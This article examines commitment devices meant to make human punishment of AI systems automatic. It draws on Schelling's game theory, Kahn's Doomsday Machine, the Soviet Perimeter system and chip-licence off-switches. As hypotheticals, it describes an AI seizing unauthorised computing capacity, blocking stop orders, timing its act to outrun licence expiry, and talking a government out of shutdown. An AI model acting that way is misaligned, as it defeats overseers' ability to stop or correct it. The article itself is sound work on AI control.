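# Commitment devices that make human punishment of AI systems automatic or binding

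## What is a commitment device, and why make punishment automatic?

A commitment device removes or penalises a later choice, so that whoever made a threat or a promise will carry it out. An everyday example, from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is the time lock on a bank vault. Nobody on the premises can open the door before morning, so a robber who knows about the lock gains nothing by threatening the manager. Accepting such a lock is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to a later action.

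For AI, such a device would bind a government, company or other group of people to penalise an AI system once it had done something forbidden, such as taking over computers without authorisation. The trigger is the observed event or condition that sets the device off. The aim is deterrence by punishment, which means preventing an act by making its expected penalty larger than its expected gain. Schaub (2009) describes the target of deterrence as comparing the expected value of complying with that of defying, and distinguishes punishment, which raises the costs of defiance, from denial, which lowers its benefits, as better computer security would.

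*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives one reason to care about penalties, using a bargaining model of humans and a far more capable AI. In the model, if the AI places no value on human welfare, humans stay as well off as they were before AI only while the AI depends on what they supply or they can impose losses on it that are large relative to what it can produce. Once the AI no longer depends on humans, their only remaining leverage is the ability to impose such losses. But a threat to punish deters only if it is credible, meaning that the threatened party has reason to believe it will be carried out. Credibility is hard to achieve when the punishment also hurts the people who order it.

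### The retaliation game

Suppose an AI system runs much of a country's freight and payments. It has been told to leave some computing capacity alone, and it can either comply or seize that capacity. If it seizes the capacity, humans decide whether to punish it, but punishing it would hurt the humans too because freight and payments would stop. The payoffs below are illustrative, and only their order and rough proportions matter.

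| Outcome | Payoff to the AI | Payoff to humans |
|---|---|---|
| The AI complies | 2 | 10 |
| The AI seizes, humans let it pass | 6 | 4 |
| The AI seizes, humans punish it | -5 | 1 |

An AI system can have payoffs without having feelings or experiences. Mohseni treats preferences as a summary of what a system reliably does, with no claim about its inner states, and the retaliation game requires only preferences in this sense.

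We can solve such a game by working backward from the last move. After a seizure, humans get 4 if they let it pass and 1 if they punish, so they let it pass. An AI system that can work this out expects 6 from seizing and 2 from complying, so it seizes. Humans end up with 4 instead of the 10 they would have got from compliance. Announcing a punishment beforehand does not help, because it does not change the humans' payoffs after a seizure. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce now is no longer the best one to carry out later.

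The order of moves matters here. If both sides wrote down complete plans in advance and compared them, "comply" and "punish any seizure" would form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its own plan alone. The AI would lose by seizing, and humans would lose nothing by planning a punishment they never have to inflict. But this equilibrium rests on an empty threat, which a one-stage table of plans doesn't show. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that Schelling's examples exposed this weakness in the game theory of the 1950s, which had mostly assumed away problems of commitment. Reinhard Selten and others later developed solution methods that account for the order of moves.

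Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, defines a threat as a declaration that one will do, if the other side acts in a certain way, something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. If one would want to do it anyway, Schelling suggests calling the declaration a "warning". A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, and she needs no device to make it believable. In the retaliation game, if the human payoff after punishing were 5 instead of 1, the threat would become a warning and would also be believable without a device. Making punishment less harmful to the humans who carry it out is therefore an alternative to making it automatic, and is probably better where possible.

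Where it is not possible, the remedy is to give up the choice. Schelling wrote in the 1956 essay that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows that he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now leave him worse off than not buying, so he would refuse, and the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

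Humans in the retaliation game can do the same. If a device punishes every seizure and they cannot stop it, the AI can no longer get 6. It gets 2 for complying and -5 for seizing, so it complies, humans get their 10, and the device never fires. Schelling observed that the more certain a threat is to be carried out, the less likely anyone is to have to carry it out. The punishment does not have to hurt the AI more than it hurts humans. If the humans' payoff from punishing were -20 instead of 1, the AI would still get 2 for complying and -5 for seizing. *Credible Commitments in Deterrence & Compellence* (Slantchev, 2014) rejects an older view in game theory that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt its target more than the party making it, as Schelling had done.

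### How likely the punishment has to be

A real device would sometimes miss. It might fail to detect the seizure, or break down. Let it punish a seizure with probability *q*. The AI's expected payoff from seizing is then

6(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 6 − 11*q*,

and the AI complies when this is below 2, that is, when *q* exceeds 4/11, or about 36%.

The same number follows from what Schelling calls a "fractional threat", a commitment to punish with a stated probability below 1. Schelling sets the target's payoff at 0 for complying, 1 for getting away with the act, and −*X* for being punished. The smallest probability that deters is then 1/(1 + *X*). On that scale the AI's payoff from being punished is −7/4, so the threshold is again 4/11. In general, the threshold is the gain from seizing unpunished rather than complying, divided by the difference between the unpunished and punished payoffs.

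The probability *q* must not depend on humans' resolve to punish after a seizure. At that point they still prefer 4 to 1, so if they act on those payoffs, they will never punish. The lottery therefore has to be out of their control, just as a certain punishment would.

If the lottery works, there is a case for keeping *q*, the probability of punishment, low. Suppose that with probability *P* the threat fails for reasons unrelated to its size, such as the message never arriving or humans misjudging what the AI system wanted. A device that always punishes gives humans an expected payoff of 10 − 9*P*, which beats the 4 they would get without a device only if *P* is below two thirds. If the device punishes with a probability just above 4/11, the expected payoff is about 10 − 7.1*P*, which beats 4 as long as *P* is below roughly 85%. The weaker device deters the same AI system and does less damage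 when deterrence fails. Schelling adds that this depends on *P* not varying with the size of the threat. If targets differ in how much the penalty matters to them, a higher probability of punishment will deter more of them, and the weaker device will have less of an advantage.

The threshold also depends on the other numbers. If seizing were worth 12 to the AI instead of 6, *q* would have to exceed 10/17, about 59%. Mohseni assumes, without claiming to prove it, that as AI systems grow more capable, the costs humans can impose on them shrink relative to what the systems can produce, while conflict becomes more costly for humans. In the retaliation game, the first trend raises the necessary *q* and the second widens the gap between the humans' payoffs of 4 and 1. Humans would then need a commitment device more, while the device would become less able to deter the AI.

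All of this assumes that the AI system recognises the threat and adjusts its behaviour to expected costs. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that an uncontrolled, self-preserving system would do so, and suggests that threatening retaliation might have no effect on it. If so, *P* is close to 1 and no value of *q* is worth choosing.

A threat also implies a promise. Schelling notes that the prospect of destruction deters only if the other side expects to be spared when it complies. A device must therefore trigger when the AI seizes control and not when it complies. It can fail in two ways that don't depend on the AI's choice. In a false alarm, the trigger condition is met although the forbidden act did not happen. In a spoofed trigger, someone deliberately causes or fakes the condition. Either can leave humans 9 points worse off, the difference between compliance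 and punishment, with no benefit. If false alarms are frequent enough, they also remove the AI's reason to comply.

### What does the binding

Slantchev groups the ways of gaining credibility by what they change. A party can reduce its own freedom of action, alter its later payoffs, or manipulate risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive AI advantage against its rivals, similarly separates costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees" that remove an option. For threats against AI systems, it seems more useful to sort devices by what enforces the commitment, because that determines whom or what an AI system would have to disable, persuade or deceive to escape punishment.

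The most literal way to make punishment automatic is to build a machine that detects the trigger and acts without anyone's approval. One variety is the dead-man switch, which acts when a regular human signal stops arriving. If the loss of control or contact leads to retaliation rather than inaction, the design is called fail-deadly. The famous example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was meant to secure a nuclear counterstrike even if the leadership was dead. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, uses a smaller example, the driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel. A second version of that essay, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, points out that a mechanism can be transparent because it is simple, and that crude mechanisms are better suited to destructive threats than to complicated trade agreements. The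 essay deals with commitments between AI systems, but the point also applies to human punishment of AI systems. So does the essay's main reservation, that a clever party can rearrange the environment in which a simple device operates.

A delegate with standing orders is a person, an office or conceivably another AI system that must punish when the trigger is met. In Schelling's example, a purchasing agent's board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, so the agent cannot pay more even if it would like to. The delegate may also have its own reasons to carry out the threat. An insurance company will sue where a private motorist would settle, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases, and Schelling also mentions giving sadists the authority to punish. In the retaliation game, a suitable delegate is someone for whom punishing is no worse than letting the seizure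 pass. The arrangement can still fail through human choice if the delegate refuses or the principal finds a way to revoke the order.

A law can bind officials if it requires them to act. A shutdown mandate is a legal rule that requires an AI system to be stopped when stated conditions are met. A shutdown power merely allows this, so it is not a commitment device, and an official still faces the same 4 and 1 as before. Schelling gives the example of an American president who negotiates within limits set by statute when Congress evidently will not reconvene to change them. If Congress could easily reconvene, the president could ask it to change the limits. The house buyer's bet has a similar flaw, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. A legal or contractual commitment binds only as long as the people who could release it cannot be reached or do not want to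 help. This is the difference between irrevocable commitments, which nobody can cancel once made, and revisable ones, which a stated procedure can cancel or change.

The last kind is a public pledge with a penalty for breaking it. The people who made the pledge can still back down, but they lose office, money or reputation if they do. In the retaliation game, letting a seizure pass is worth 3 more to humans than punishing it, so the penalty must be greater than 3 to make the threat credible. Someone must also decide whether the pledge was broken. Schelling remarks that negotiators who want to retreat look for a reading of their earlier words under which they never retreated, and that a helpful opponent may supply one. An AI system that is good at argument could do the same for a government looking for an excuse not to shut it down.

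Any commitment device works only if the other side knows about it. Schelling calls the tactic "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless it is evident to the party it is meant to influence. If the device is secret, the AI's estimate of *q* stays at zero, and humans bear the device's risks without deterring the AI.

### Punishment, incapacitation and the developer

Public discussion often confuses punishing an AI system with incapacitating it. Punishment imposes a cost in order to deter, while incapacitation stops a system to end harm that it is doing or is about to do. Switching a system off can be either. A rough test is whether anyone would still want to do it if the harm were already over and could not recur. If so, it is punishment. Cutting a system's power during an attack passes for ordinary self-defence, and announcing that one will do so is usually what Schelling calls a warning,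 because people would want to do it anyway. The announcement becomes a threat, and raises the problem of commitment, when cutting the power would also cut off hospitals, because people may then be reluctant to follow through.

Incapacitation can deter as a by-product. If humans reliably stop a system before it can use what it seized, the AI's payoff of 6 from seizing falls, and once it falls below 2 the AI has no reason to seize. This is denial in Schaub's sense, and it works without any penalty. A threat of punishment, by contrast, has to hold even when the system has already benefited and stopping it would recover nothing.

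Mohseni uses "sanction" for any loss imposed on a misaligned variant of an AI system, including its retirement by the developer or the departure of its customers. In Mohseni's model, misaligned variants spread if and only if the chance of detecting them, multiplied by the fraction of their resources that a sanction removes, is smaller than the share of resources that aligned variants leave to humans. Although this condition looks much like a deterrence threshold, it does not require a variant to foresee the sanction. The sanction works by selection, as culling does in a herd, and would work equally well on systems that could not understand a threat. Mohseni also recommends building commitment devices while humans still have leverage, but these would bind the AI to future terms, whereas a device that makes human punishment automatic binds the humans.

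It matters whether a penalty falls on the AI system or on its developer. A fine on a company changes the company's incentives, but it affects an AI system's decisions only if the system gives weight to its developer's losses, or if the fine leads the developer to do something to the system. Many "kill switch" proposals combine incapacitation of the AI system with penalties for the developer. One example is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would authorise the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch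 under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $2 million a day for a company without the required switch and up to $20 million a day for one that defies an order. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* reports that after an emergency order the company would also have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so the order would stop the system without destroying it.

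## Has anyone built an automatic retaliation machine?

The Soviet Union came close with Perimeter, a system it put into service in 1985 to launch a nuclear counterstrike after an attack had killed the country's leaders. But the evidence mostly suggests that a few officers in a bunker still had to decide whether to fire. An American strategist had already imagined a fully automatic machine and rejected it.

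### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described such a machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn imagines the United States spending perhaps $10 billion on a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. The device sits thousands of feet underground, beyond an enemy's reach, and a computer connects it to hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the United States, the computer sets it off.

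The appeal is the same as in the retaliation game, since the machine would retaliate even if the president had second thoughts. In another passage of the book, quoted in Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), Kahn remarks that a president who calmed down long enough to think would see that nothing could undo the damage, and that revenge might make less sense than making the best of things.

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. His machine is frightening and inexorable, it would persuade any enemy who believed in it, and $10 billion is cheap for something that was supposed to make other defences unnecessary. His position on accidents is less clear. He calls coding errors an important technical consideration, but in a sentence that Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* reproduces in full, he credits the machine with minimising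 the probability of accidents and miscalculations. The machine plainly fails on control. If deterrence broke down, it would kill too many people, and it "kills them too automatically", with no chance for a human to intervene. Kahn thought that replacing the computer with a button for political leaders would not solve the problem, because no government would pay billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world.

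A device that people can stop is less certain to fire, so there is a trade-off between certainty and control. Kahn concluded that certainty can come with drawbacks too great to accept. The same is true in the retaliation game once punishing is bad enough for humans. If punishing left humans with a payoff of −1,000 instead of 1, a device that always punishes would be worth having only if the threat failed less than about 0.6% of the time, rather than less than two thirds of the time.

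Kahn had worried that some colonel would read him and draw up a formal requirement for the device, but he found that nearly everyone thought it unacceptable. He judged that most decision-makers would rather make concessions to the point of surrender, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than accept it. Wohlstetter also reports from the book that, given a choice between an invulnerable deterrent with a 1% risk of accidental war and an accident-proof one that a clever attack could defeat, most people chose the accident-proof one.

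Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) parodied the machine. A rogue American general sends his bombers against the Soviet Union, whose ambassador then reveals that a doomsday device will go off in response to any nuclear attack. As Thompson (2009) recounts in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article for Wired, Dr. Strangelove protests that a secret device is pointless, and the ambassador replies that it was going to be announced on Monday. Announcing the device might still not have prevented the attack, because the threat would have had to deter a general acting without orders as well as his government.

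### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners feared "decapitation", a strike that kills the leadership before it can order a response. Thompson writes that after the United States placed Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, the planners assumed they would have 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack and the first impact. Development of Perimeter had already begun in 1974, according to Beudot's article *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which draws on the journalist David E. Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

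Thompson's account relies largely on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped build the system. Perimeter was normally semi-dormant, and a high official had to switch it on in a crisis. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors then monitored Soviet soil for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system checked whether any communication link to the General Staff, the military high command, still worked. If a link worked and no further signs of attack appeared for probably 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down, because someone was presumably alive to give orders. If no link worked, it transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

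Switching the system on meant authorising a launch in advance as well as starting the sensors. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the New York Times article that made the system public, Blair (1993) explains that the General Staff would send a radio station a "fail deadly" message containing part of the codes that normally stop lower ranks from launching missiles. The station could not fire anything without this message. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of the reference book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, similarly states that any strike without the supreme commander's direct order required his prior authorisation. He would probably give this authorisation early in a conflict.

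Once the crew acted, command rockets would take off and broadcast launch orders by radio as they flew over the missile fields. Blair gives the flight time as 30 minutes, and the chapter gives the transmission time as 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their own crews. This was the most automated part of the system, and it removed a weakness seen in earlier exercises, when many officers who received a launch order had tried to call headquarters to confirm it, according to Beudot, who cites Hoffman's book.

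The Soviet military tested this chain on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing remarkable in them. Blair, a former American missile launch officer, later reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to them, and one of those missiles launched from its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The exercise showed that an order could travel from the station to a missile hundreds of miles away, but it could hardly have shown whether the sensors would recognise a real attack.

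### How automatic was it?

In 1993 Blair wrote that the machine needed only a small team present, to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that everything else was automated. On this account the team makes no decisions.

In later accounts, a human decides whether to launch. The reference chapter, which draws mainly on Blair's own 1995 book, *Global Zero Alert for Nuclear Forces*, describes an original plan for what amounted to a dead-man switch. A leader who received an early and uncertain warning could start the system, then cancel it if the warning proved false. If the system received no order to stop within a set period, the command rockets would launch by themselves. The planners abandoned this design because the order to stop might not work. The chapter concludes that the Soviet Union by all indications never deployed the automatic version, and that the rockets launch on a human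 order.

Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, gave separate testimony to the American researcher John Hines in September 1993. Hines's notes appear in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed a system with seismic, light and radiation sensors that would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of another general, and the trigger "was never realized".

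Some of the disagreement is about names. Surikov used "Dead Hand" for the trigger that Akhromeev rejected. The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, a review of the book, also uses the name for an abandoned scheme in which computers would order retaliation "without human control", and uses "Perimeter" for the system that went on duty in 1985. Thompson uses both names for one machine. David E. Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of the book, describes how Soviet leaders had second thoughts about full automation and built a semi-automatic system that left the decision to three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker.

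Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985, and that the people in the bunker "can" launch, a word he asked to underline. But he was also a source for much of the other evidence. He gave Blair key details in the early 1990s, Hoffman knew him, and the reference chapter cites two of his publications, so the agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it first appears. Surikov is a more useful check because he worked on the trigger itself. He and Yarynich agree that the high command refused to let sensors launch missiles without a human decision, and that seems the safest conclusion. It is less certain that the sensors ever worked as Thompson describes, since Surikov's account could mean that nobody installed them.

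Opinions differ on whether the crew would have fired. According to Beudot, Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button. Yarynich believed they might see no point in it with half the globe already destroyed. When asked what he would do himself, he told Thompson he could not say. This is the same problem as in the retaliation game, except that a junior officer makes the decision instead of the leader.

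Relying on a human crew may weaken deterrence less than one would expect. In the retaliation game, the probability of retaliation had to be about 36% to deter an attack, so a crew that fired half the time would be enough if everything else worked. But if leaders switched the device on in only seven crises out of ten, the overall probability would drop to 35% and the threat would fail. The crew adds a check against false alarms, and RAND lists a false indication of attack by this system as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

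### Why keep it secret?

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it, and Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when it was built, said that his own side had never told him about it. In a 2012 article for West Hawaii Today, written after Yarynich's death, Hoffman recalls that Yarynich called the secrecy utter stupidity because, as Dr. Strangelove points out in the film, such a machine can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists.

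Thompson attributes the silence partly to a fear that the Americans would work out how to disable the system. With any commitment device, the evidence that convinces an opponent it is real may also help the opponent defeat it.

His main explanation is that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet leadership, as both Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told him. A leader who saw an ambiguous radar warning had minutes to choose between launching at once and perhaps losing the ability to launch. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Explosions on Soviet soil are much easier to confirm than distant launches. If the warning was a false alarm, such as a flock of geese, the system would stand down. On this view, keeping the device secret from Washington did not defeat its purpose, because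 the intended audience was in Moscow.

The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence that it worked. Both witnesses were Soviet insiders speaking more than twenty years later, and Thompson's article describes no occasion when a leader held back because of Perimeter. Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because knowledgeable leaders did not believe that their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively. That explains why someone might have wanted Perimeter, but it doesn't suggest that having it changed the posture. Pre-emption was still under discussion decades later. In a 2018 interview that Russian Defense Policy translated in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said that Perimeter had been modernised, but also that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes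 if American missiles returned to Europe. Evidence from this one system can't establish whether binding retaliation calms crises in general.

### Binding through people

The United States solved the same problem with less automation and less secrecy. From 1961 to 1990 it kept an aircraft, called Looking Glass, in the air at all times, and it told the Soviet Union about it. The crew could order missile launches if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. The United States also had command rockets and sensors for nuclear explosions, but Thompson writes that it never combined them into an automatic system, for fear of accidents. Blair adds that American commanders had authority to order retaliation under roughly the conditions that would have triggered Perimeter, which were lost contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions at home.

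Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister can instruct them to retaliate, hold fire, or use their own judgement. Unlike Perimeter, which was kept secret, the letters are publicly known, but almost nobody knows their content. An attacker therefore has to allow for some chance of retaliation, even if the prime minister has privately ruled it out.

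The letters bind by giving a commander standing orders. This requires no sensors to detect an attack or computer to interpret it, but the commander must still judge whether the government is gone. The prime minister can replace the letter at any time before that happens, but nobody can withdraw it afterwards because its author is dead. This irrevocability is hard to copy in the retaliation game, where the humans who would prefer to let a seizure pass are still alive and can call off the retaliation.

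### The American proposal of 2019

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving a president too little time to act. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. They suggested that the president could approve responses in advance and leave an AI-based system to detect an attack, select one of those responses and direct it. They acknowledged that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system itself would assess the attack and choose the response.

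They were not certain that it would work. They pointed out that an AI system can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, while nuclear war offers no such practice. They also set out three alternatives: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of pre-emption, and deploying weapons that would put adversaries under the same time pressure. They wrote that whether the United States built the AI system was not their primary concern.

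O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the claim that warning time had shrunk. Russia's new glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time, and cruise missiles off the American coast had been a danger for decades. His more general objection is that information in a crisis is unreliable. Go players can see where every piece is, but an adversary will feed false data to sensors and attack the networks that carry it. A system that reacts to every gap in its data is dangerous, and O'Brien questioned whether one that tolerates such gaps would solve the problem any better than the humans it replaces. He preferred mobile command posts, backup infrastructure, a refuellable presidential aircraft, or simply giving submarines a letter of last resort.

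This second objection seems stronger because it applies to any device whose trigger has to be inferred from data that an opponent can corrupt, regardless of missile flight times.

The United States, Britain and France committed themselves in 2022 to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. These are political statements without any means of inspection, and Russia is not a party to either. Perimeter is no longer much of a secret. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, but his remark revealed nothing about how the system is configured now. The public evidence on its condition still consists mostly of remarks by former officers such as Yesin.

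### From missiles to AI systems

Engineers could build most of an automatic retaliation system with 1980s technology, but the people in charge chose to keep a human in it. Perimeter was also a narrower commitment than the retaliation game requires. It was designed for the case in which leaders were dead, and it shut down if they turned out to be alive, which returned the choice to them. A device to punish an AI system would have to work while its owners were alive, in full contact with it and regretted installing it, and none of the systems described here did that.

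The trigger would also be different. Nuclear explosions are hard to mistake for anything else at close range because they shake the ground and emit light and radiation, but an AI system's seizure of computing capacity might look like ordinary use. Another of Kahn's inventions, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, is a closer precedent in this respect. Its computer would have extensive information about world affairs, and the United States would publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union was forbidden to do. If the computer detected any violation, the machine would end the world. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to respond by rushing out its own machine and code. He thought each side's code would probably begin by forbidding the other side's machine.

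The historical record does not show whether such a device deters attacks. Perimeter was secret for its first eight years, so it could not have influenced American decisions during that time unless the secret leaked. Lowther and McGiffin assert that the United States learned of it and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. That would be a reaction to the device, but they do not say when it happened, and their claim is hard to reconcile with Shultz's statement that he had never heard of Perimeter. The absence of an American attack is not evidence that Perimeter deterred one, because the Soviet Union also had thousands of warheads under ordinary command.

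## What would an automatic punishment of an AI system consist of?

An automatic punishment needs four parts. A detector registers the forbidden act, a decision rule determines the response to the detector's readings, an executor carries out that response, and the penalty is what the AI system loses. In Perimeter's design, the sensors were the detector, the check for a working link to the General Staff and the crew in the bunker made up the decision rule, the command rockets were the executor, and the missiles were the penalty.

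The detector, the rule and the executor must all work for a penalty to be imposed. If each works 70% of the time and they fail independently, a penalty follows about 34% of seizures, just below the 36% that deterrence requires in the retaliation game.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small but complete example of an automatic penalty. Each AI chip would be sealed in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. If sensors detected tampering with the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys without human approval. Its makers could also design it to blow microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the chip. The tamper response would be separate from the monitoring processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. However, this penalises people who interfere with hardware, and it can be automatic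 because breaking a seal is a simple physical event, unlike most things an AI system might do wrong.

### Detecting the act and deciding what follows

In the retaliation game, the forbidden act is seizing computing capacity. A meter on a chip can count operations, but the count is the same whether or not anyone authorised the work. The monitoring processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could verify more, such as how much computation went into training a model or that a set of chips did no AI work in a given month, but it could not establish who really benefits from a computation.

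A chip could enforce a limit on the size of training runs without outside help, but it could not enforce a rule against causing harm, because hardware cannot judge whether harm occurred. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models the governance of AI agents, divides the work into two loops. In the slow loop, people decide whether a system may continue and sign a licence, and in the fast loop the chip enforces that licence offline. Judging harm belongs to the slow loop. But if people make that judgment after a seizure, they have the same reason as before to leave it unpunished.

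They may also be unsure whom to punish. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. An automatic device would need a rule, written beforehand, for determining who was responsible.

### Four possible penalties

| Penalty | Can people undo it? | Main cost to humans |
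|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Yes, by restarting the system | Loss of its services while it is off |
| Deletion of weights | No, if every copy is gone | Loss of its services until a replacement exists, and of the money spent on training |
| Retraining | Yes, if someone kept the old weights | Time, computing power and perhaps some useful abilities |
| Loss of computing power | Yes, unless the chips are destroyed | Slower or missing services, including those of other programs on the same chips |

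In the retaliation game, suspension is enough to stop freight and payments, so even a reversible penalty may be expensive for people. How much a suspension affects the AI system depends on the system's goals. A month's suspension would ruin a plan that has to succeed this week, but might hardly affect a system whose goals lie decades ahead.

Deletion is more severe, but it destroys evidence that investigators would want, which is one reason to preserve the weights instead. If a copy has escaped, deletion removes only the copies that humans still control.

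Retraining is an odd punishment because developers would want to retrain a system that had seized computers even if they didn't mean to punish it. Announcing it in advance is therefore closer to a warning than to a threat. Retraining penalizes only a system that prefers to keep its current goals. It would also be hard to automate, because someone has to choose the new training and check whether it worked.

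Loss of computing power is the easiest penalty to adjust. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that an expired licence could slow a chip instead of shutting it off. A commitment device could take away a tenth of a system's computing power for a small violation and all of it for a large one, and the loss to humans would grow roughly in proportion.

### Chips that stop unless people renew a licence

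Engineers have worked out the executor in more detail than the other parts. They usually favour a dead-man switch, in which an AI chip runs only while it holds a licence that people must keep renewing. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends such "operating licenses" for chips in data centres and argues that they require neither secret monitoring of users nor back doors in the hardware (CNAS, 2024).

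*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple design called offline licensing, which builds on proposals from researchers at CNAS and RAND. Its immediate purpose was to make smuggled or stolen chips useless. A licence is a small file that names one chip and gives it an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs the file with a private cryptographic key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. The chip then records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops computing unless it finds another licence.

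Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last almost six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. The chip does not need an internet connection, because someone could deliver the licence on a physical drive (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) observes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places without internet access. Petrie and colleagues add that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because its owner controls what information reaches it. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that had taken over its owner's network. It could block an order to stop, but to keep running it would need a licence that only people could renew.

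The 2025 design puts thousands of small circuits into each chip. Each one checks for a current licence and blocks some essential operation if it finds none. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100 AI chip. Having so many keeps the chip locked even if some fail.

#### How long the punishment takes

Suppose each chip's licence lasts 30 days and is renewed only when it runs out, with renewal dates spread evenly across the chips. If people stop renewing the licences, the chips keep working for 15 days on average and 30 at most. After ten days, two thirds are still working. Shorter licences reduce this delay, but an accidental loss of contact then stops more chips, as the following figures for a five-day loss show.

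| Licence length | Average delay before a chip stops | Longest delay | Share of chips that a five-day loss of contact stops | Average working time lost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 17% | 0.4 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 71% | 1.8 days |
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 1 day | 100% | 4.5 days |

Petrie (2025) suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore contact, and satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. The 2024 design would also let a chip hold several licences at once, to avoid needless interruptions. Each extra 30-day licence would add 30 days to the delay.

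The delay can decide whether the threat deters. Suppose all the chips renew on the same day, and the AI system needs seven days to get what it wants from the capacity it has seized and loses nothing if it is stopped after that. If the seizure comes at a random moment and people stop renewing at once, a 30-day licence has a 7/30 chance, or about 23%, of running out within those seven days. That is too low to deter in the retaliation game, where the licence would have to be shorter than about 19 days. But an AI system may choose when to act, so a careful designer would plan for the longest delay and set a licence of less than seven days.

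### Does a licence commit anyone?

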